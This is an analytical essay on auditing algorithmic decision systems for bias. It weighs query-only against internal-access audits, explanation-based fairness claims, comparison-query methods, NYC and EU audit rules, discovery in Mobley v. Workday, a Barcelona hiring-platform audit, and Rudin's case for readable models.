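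An auditor who can only query a model can't tell who should have received a different answer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes tests that an auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To compare true positive rates with these tests, the auditor must sample only people already known to have had the good outcome. An auditor of the lender would therefore need repayment records and, like the lender, would have none for refused applicants.

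In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor estimate the gap between two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps, then trained separate networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was reasonably large. As they point out, a gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

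Seeing the model's internals mattered much more for checking whether the reported answers were genuine. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. Adding the scores and all the internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. The classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large commercial model. But a regulator that wants to know the size of a gap should probably ask for more data first, and insist on seeing the internals when it doubts the answers or wants to know the cause.

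Evidence from inside a model can also make a report look better founded than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gave an AI auditor different kinds of evidence on 60 cases, including a control in which the internal evidence came from the wrong case. Internal evidence changed what the reports cited, but according to the study, citing such evidence does not make it valid.

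### Can explanations certify a fair procedure?

Many auditors try to get around opacity by computing explanations, such as Shapley values, from a model's inputs and outputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that such explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly.

In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The explanations show that it penalized one of them more for debt and rewarded the other more for income. The outcomes are equal, but the model has judged the two by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard define fairness here as

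P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

where E(X) is the explanation of a decision, X_rel stands for the features relevant to the task, and A is the protected attribute. People with the same relevant features should get the same range of explanations, whatever their group.

Their proposition is that any explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. They conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" and call the barrier permanent.

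The proof supports only a narrower conclusion. It compares two models that agree on every input the auditor submits but differ on some other inputs. If two models agree on every possible input, any explanation computed only from inputs and outputs is the same for both models for every applicant. Since the definition judges fairness by these explanations, either both models pass or neither does.

Two programs that reach the same decisions in different ways may be equally unfair. In the earlier example, a bank approves keen borrowers in white zip codes and only borrowers who are not keen in Black ones. One program might first work out whether a zip code is mostly Black and then choose a rule. Another might look up the answer in a table with eight entries, one for each combination of zip code and keenness. The two programs make the same decision about each applicant, and would still agree if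 the applicant moved to a different zip code. An auditor could expose the discrimination in either program with eight queries.

The two programs differ only in their intermediate steps and perhaps in why someone wrote them that way. Still, a person may reasonably object to being sorted by race even when it doesn't affect the result, and in US law a discriminatory purpose can make a neutral rule count as disparate treatment. But a model's weights are poor evidence of anyone's purpose, and an investigator would learn more from design documents and staff messages.

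In Popoola and Sheppard's own example, queries would probably be enough. If a model subtracts more for debt in one group, it will normally refuse people from that group at some level of debt where it approves otherwise identical people from the other. Querying the model with a matched pair near that level would reveal the double standard.

Most of the problem therefore comes from seeing only a sample, and an auditor can calculate how much a sample might miss. Suppose an auditor draws n applications at random from those the model handles, changes the applicant's group on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true share of affected applications is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 3,000 applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than 0.1% of applications.

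At a lender with a million applicants a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 people. The limit is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the sample, it has only 30 applications, and the auditor can rule out only effects above about 10% within that group.

Popoola and Sheppard are right that no such audit can guarantee that a model never treats anyone unfairly. But an audit can put an upper limit on how often this happens, and they are too pessimistic if they mean it can't. The limit depends on the test cases resembling real ones, so an auditor should draw them from the log of past decisions and check that the model gives the same answers again.

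They also argue that unlimited data would not help, because each person in the data belongs to only one group. This is a serious obstacle to finding out what someone would have earned had they belonged to another group, but an auditor can still submit the same file twice, changing only the group.

### Auditing by comparison

An auditor who can make enough queries can train a copy of the model, which is one reason companies resist audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a type of query that reveals less. The auditor submits data for one person from group A and one from group B, and the owner returns only the difference between the two decisions. The difference is +1 if the model approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both.

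The average reply equals the gap in selection rates. The lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. A random pair, with one applicant from each group, gives +1 if only the applicant from A is approved (probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) and −1 if only the applicant from B is approved (probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The average is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is the 30-point gap.

To save queries, their method learns to predict the replies:

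1. List all the comparison rules that the model might be following.
2. Draw a random pair of people.
3. If all the remaining rules predict the same reply for the pair, skip it. Otherwise, ask the owner.
4. Remove the rules that the reply contradicts, and repeat.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule is wrong about no more than a share ε of random pairs. Each wrong prediction is off by at most 2, so the estimated gap is within 2ε of the true one. The number of queries needed is at most of the order of

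(d + log(4/δ)) / ε

where d measures how complicated the possible rules are. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles this bound, whereas with simple random sampling it quadruples the number of queries. Ajarra and Basu also proved a lower limit on the number of queries, which in many cases is close to what their method needs.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor's list includes the model's true rule. That assumption is reasonable for a simple scoring formula, but for a large neural network d may be so big that the guarantee is useless. Random sampling needs no such list, and about 770 ordinary queries per group are enough to measure a gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is.

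Ajarra and Basu describe a trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing, and illustrate it with experiments on three small datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. After 1,000 queries, their method generally estimated the gap more accurately than the two main alternatives. But an auditor who reconstructed the model exactly could reduce the error to essentially zero, and would then have a copy of the model. Ajarra and Basu measure the loss of confidentiality by how many candidate models the replies rule out. If the auditor starts with 1,000 candidates and 20 remain, the loss is log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits.

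Another version of the method handles unreliable replies by querying several similar pairs and taking the most common answer, which works only if most of the answers are right. In one test on COMPAS data, where each reply had a 40% chance of being corrupted, the method's error rose from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstructing the model rose from zero to 0.074.

The comparisons hide fewer individual decisions than they seem to, because a reply of +1 or −1 reveals both people's decisions. In the lender's case, half of all random pairs would get one of these replies. The replies also don't determine the impact ratio. If the lender instead approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B, random pairs would produce the same mix of replies, but the impact ratio would be 0.4 instead of 0.625. An auditor applying the four-fifths threshold would need at least one group's approval rate as well.

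There are ways to protect a model besides restricting queries. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any tests they like on a system that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work at a secure site under legal duties of confidentiality. A regulator that can arrange such access has little reason to accept comparisons alone.

### Audit duties in New York and Europe

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, relies mainly on published statistics. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers using an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. However, the law covers a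 tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers often decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites an earlier study by Wright and colleagues in which 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. The published figures don't show whether most of the tools are fair or whether employers with poor results tend to conclude that the law doesn't cover them.

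In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints and received very few. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper.

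Better call routing would help, but complaints are a poor way to discover this kind of bias because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool scored anyone else. The department would learn more by picking employers at random and asking each one for its records.

Other states have different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, require employers to notify applicants but not to audit the tools. Courts there may consider whether a company tested for bias, so companies have some reason to test, but no reason to publish the results.

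The EU AI Act allows authorities to look much further into high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 74 lets authorities inspect training data and, if other checks are not enough, source code. Providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor how their systems perform after release. But Article 43 generally lets providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee that an outsider will examine each system.

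The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Galdón-Clavell points out that the monitoring duty in Article 72 is difficult in practice because it falls on the provider, while most of the records of who applied and who was rejected belong to the employer.

### Discovery in the Workday case

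Courts can order a company to hand over records that an auditor can only request. The main test of this power for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California in which job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Some of the surviving claims are under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. By September the applicants were seeking to sue as a class, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege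 Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

On 10 November Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings, which the court will consider on 9 March 2027. The filings contain only Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them.

Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that each employer chose whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the great majority of the 15,000 people. According to the company, the data from discovery contains no ages, and the applicants' expert neither analyzed age nor gave an opinion on what caused the rejections.

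Discovery can in principle reveal which employers used a feature, how the feature scored each applicant and what the company's staff knew about bias. It can't recover information that nobody recorded. The people who joined the age claim could supply their own ages, but comparing them with younger applicants would also require the ages of those applicants, who have no reason to join.

Workday also points out that the applicants' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected, and their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software had any effect. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants before and after an employer enabled a feature.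 This requires records of everyone who applied, including those who were hired.

### Testing a whole hiring process in Barcelona

Even full access to a model might not explain a gap if people choose the model's inputs and decide how to use its outputs. Barcelona's economic development agency, Barcelona Activa, runs a service that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search TalentClue, a commercial platform, choose a shortlist from the results and send it to the employer.

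Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing firm Eticas, studied about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
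| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force. The agency may have excluded them or never reached them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

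The near-equal hiring figures describe the outcome of the whole process, which depends on employers' choices as well as the software, so Galdón-Clavell isn't quite right to present them as what a test of the model's outputs would have found. Testing the model would mean submitting matched profiles to TalentClue and checking whether changing the sex changed the results. The platform also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, so such a test might find nothing wrong even if analysts were using the platform to exclude women.

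Records of the whole process can show such a gap, but in this case they did not show its cause. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how its search works. The agency had kept no record of the analysts' search terms, filters or reasons for rejecting candidates. The data also lacked information on skills and experience, and 24% of records did not give a gender. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the software and the analysts.

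The result of an audit would also have depended on its date. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no known repair to the system. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, but that alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring with the support of independent evaluators. Firms like Eticas could sell that service, but the advice is still good. An agency could begin cheaply by saving each search, its filters and a sample of the profiles that the search excluded.

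### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organizations should avoid much of this difficulty by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that was always right could replace the model. For data with meaningful features, such as a criminal record or a loan file, Rudin thinks a readable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one.

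Rudin gives the example of a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court has their age and number of offenses right. An auditor can work out the prediction for any defendant without submitting a query, so the audit is not limited to a sample of predictions.

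Reading these rules doesn't settle whether they are fair. The first one treats young men differently from young women, which anyone can now see and dispute. The rules also share COMPAS's problem of predicting arrests rather than offenses. An auditor still needs data on the defendants to find out how many Black and how many white defendants the rules would classify as dangerous.

Popoola and Sheppard rate readable models as able to meet four of their five requirements for fair explanations and partly able to meet the fifth, which is that people in every group can understand and use the explanation. But a given readable model may not meet them. The program at St George's and Amsterdam's Smart Check were both readable, and both disadvantaged some groups.

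Text and images raise a further difficulty, because a person or a model has to turn them into readable features. In Isley and colleagues' admissions rubric, for example, language models scored applicants on each criterion, so an auditor could see how much a criterion counted without knowing why an applicant had scored badly on it.

Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of facts like the lender's. Before using an opaque model on such data, a lender should have to build a readable one and show how much accuracy it would lose by using that instead. For chest X-rays, the loss could be large, and a hospital shouldn't give up a model that finds more disease just because nobody can read it.
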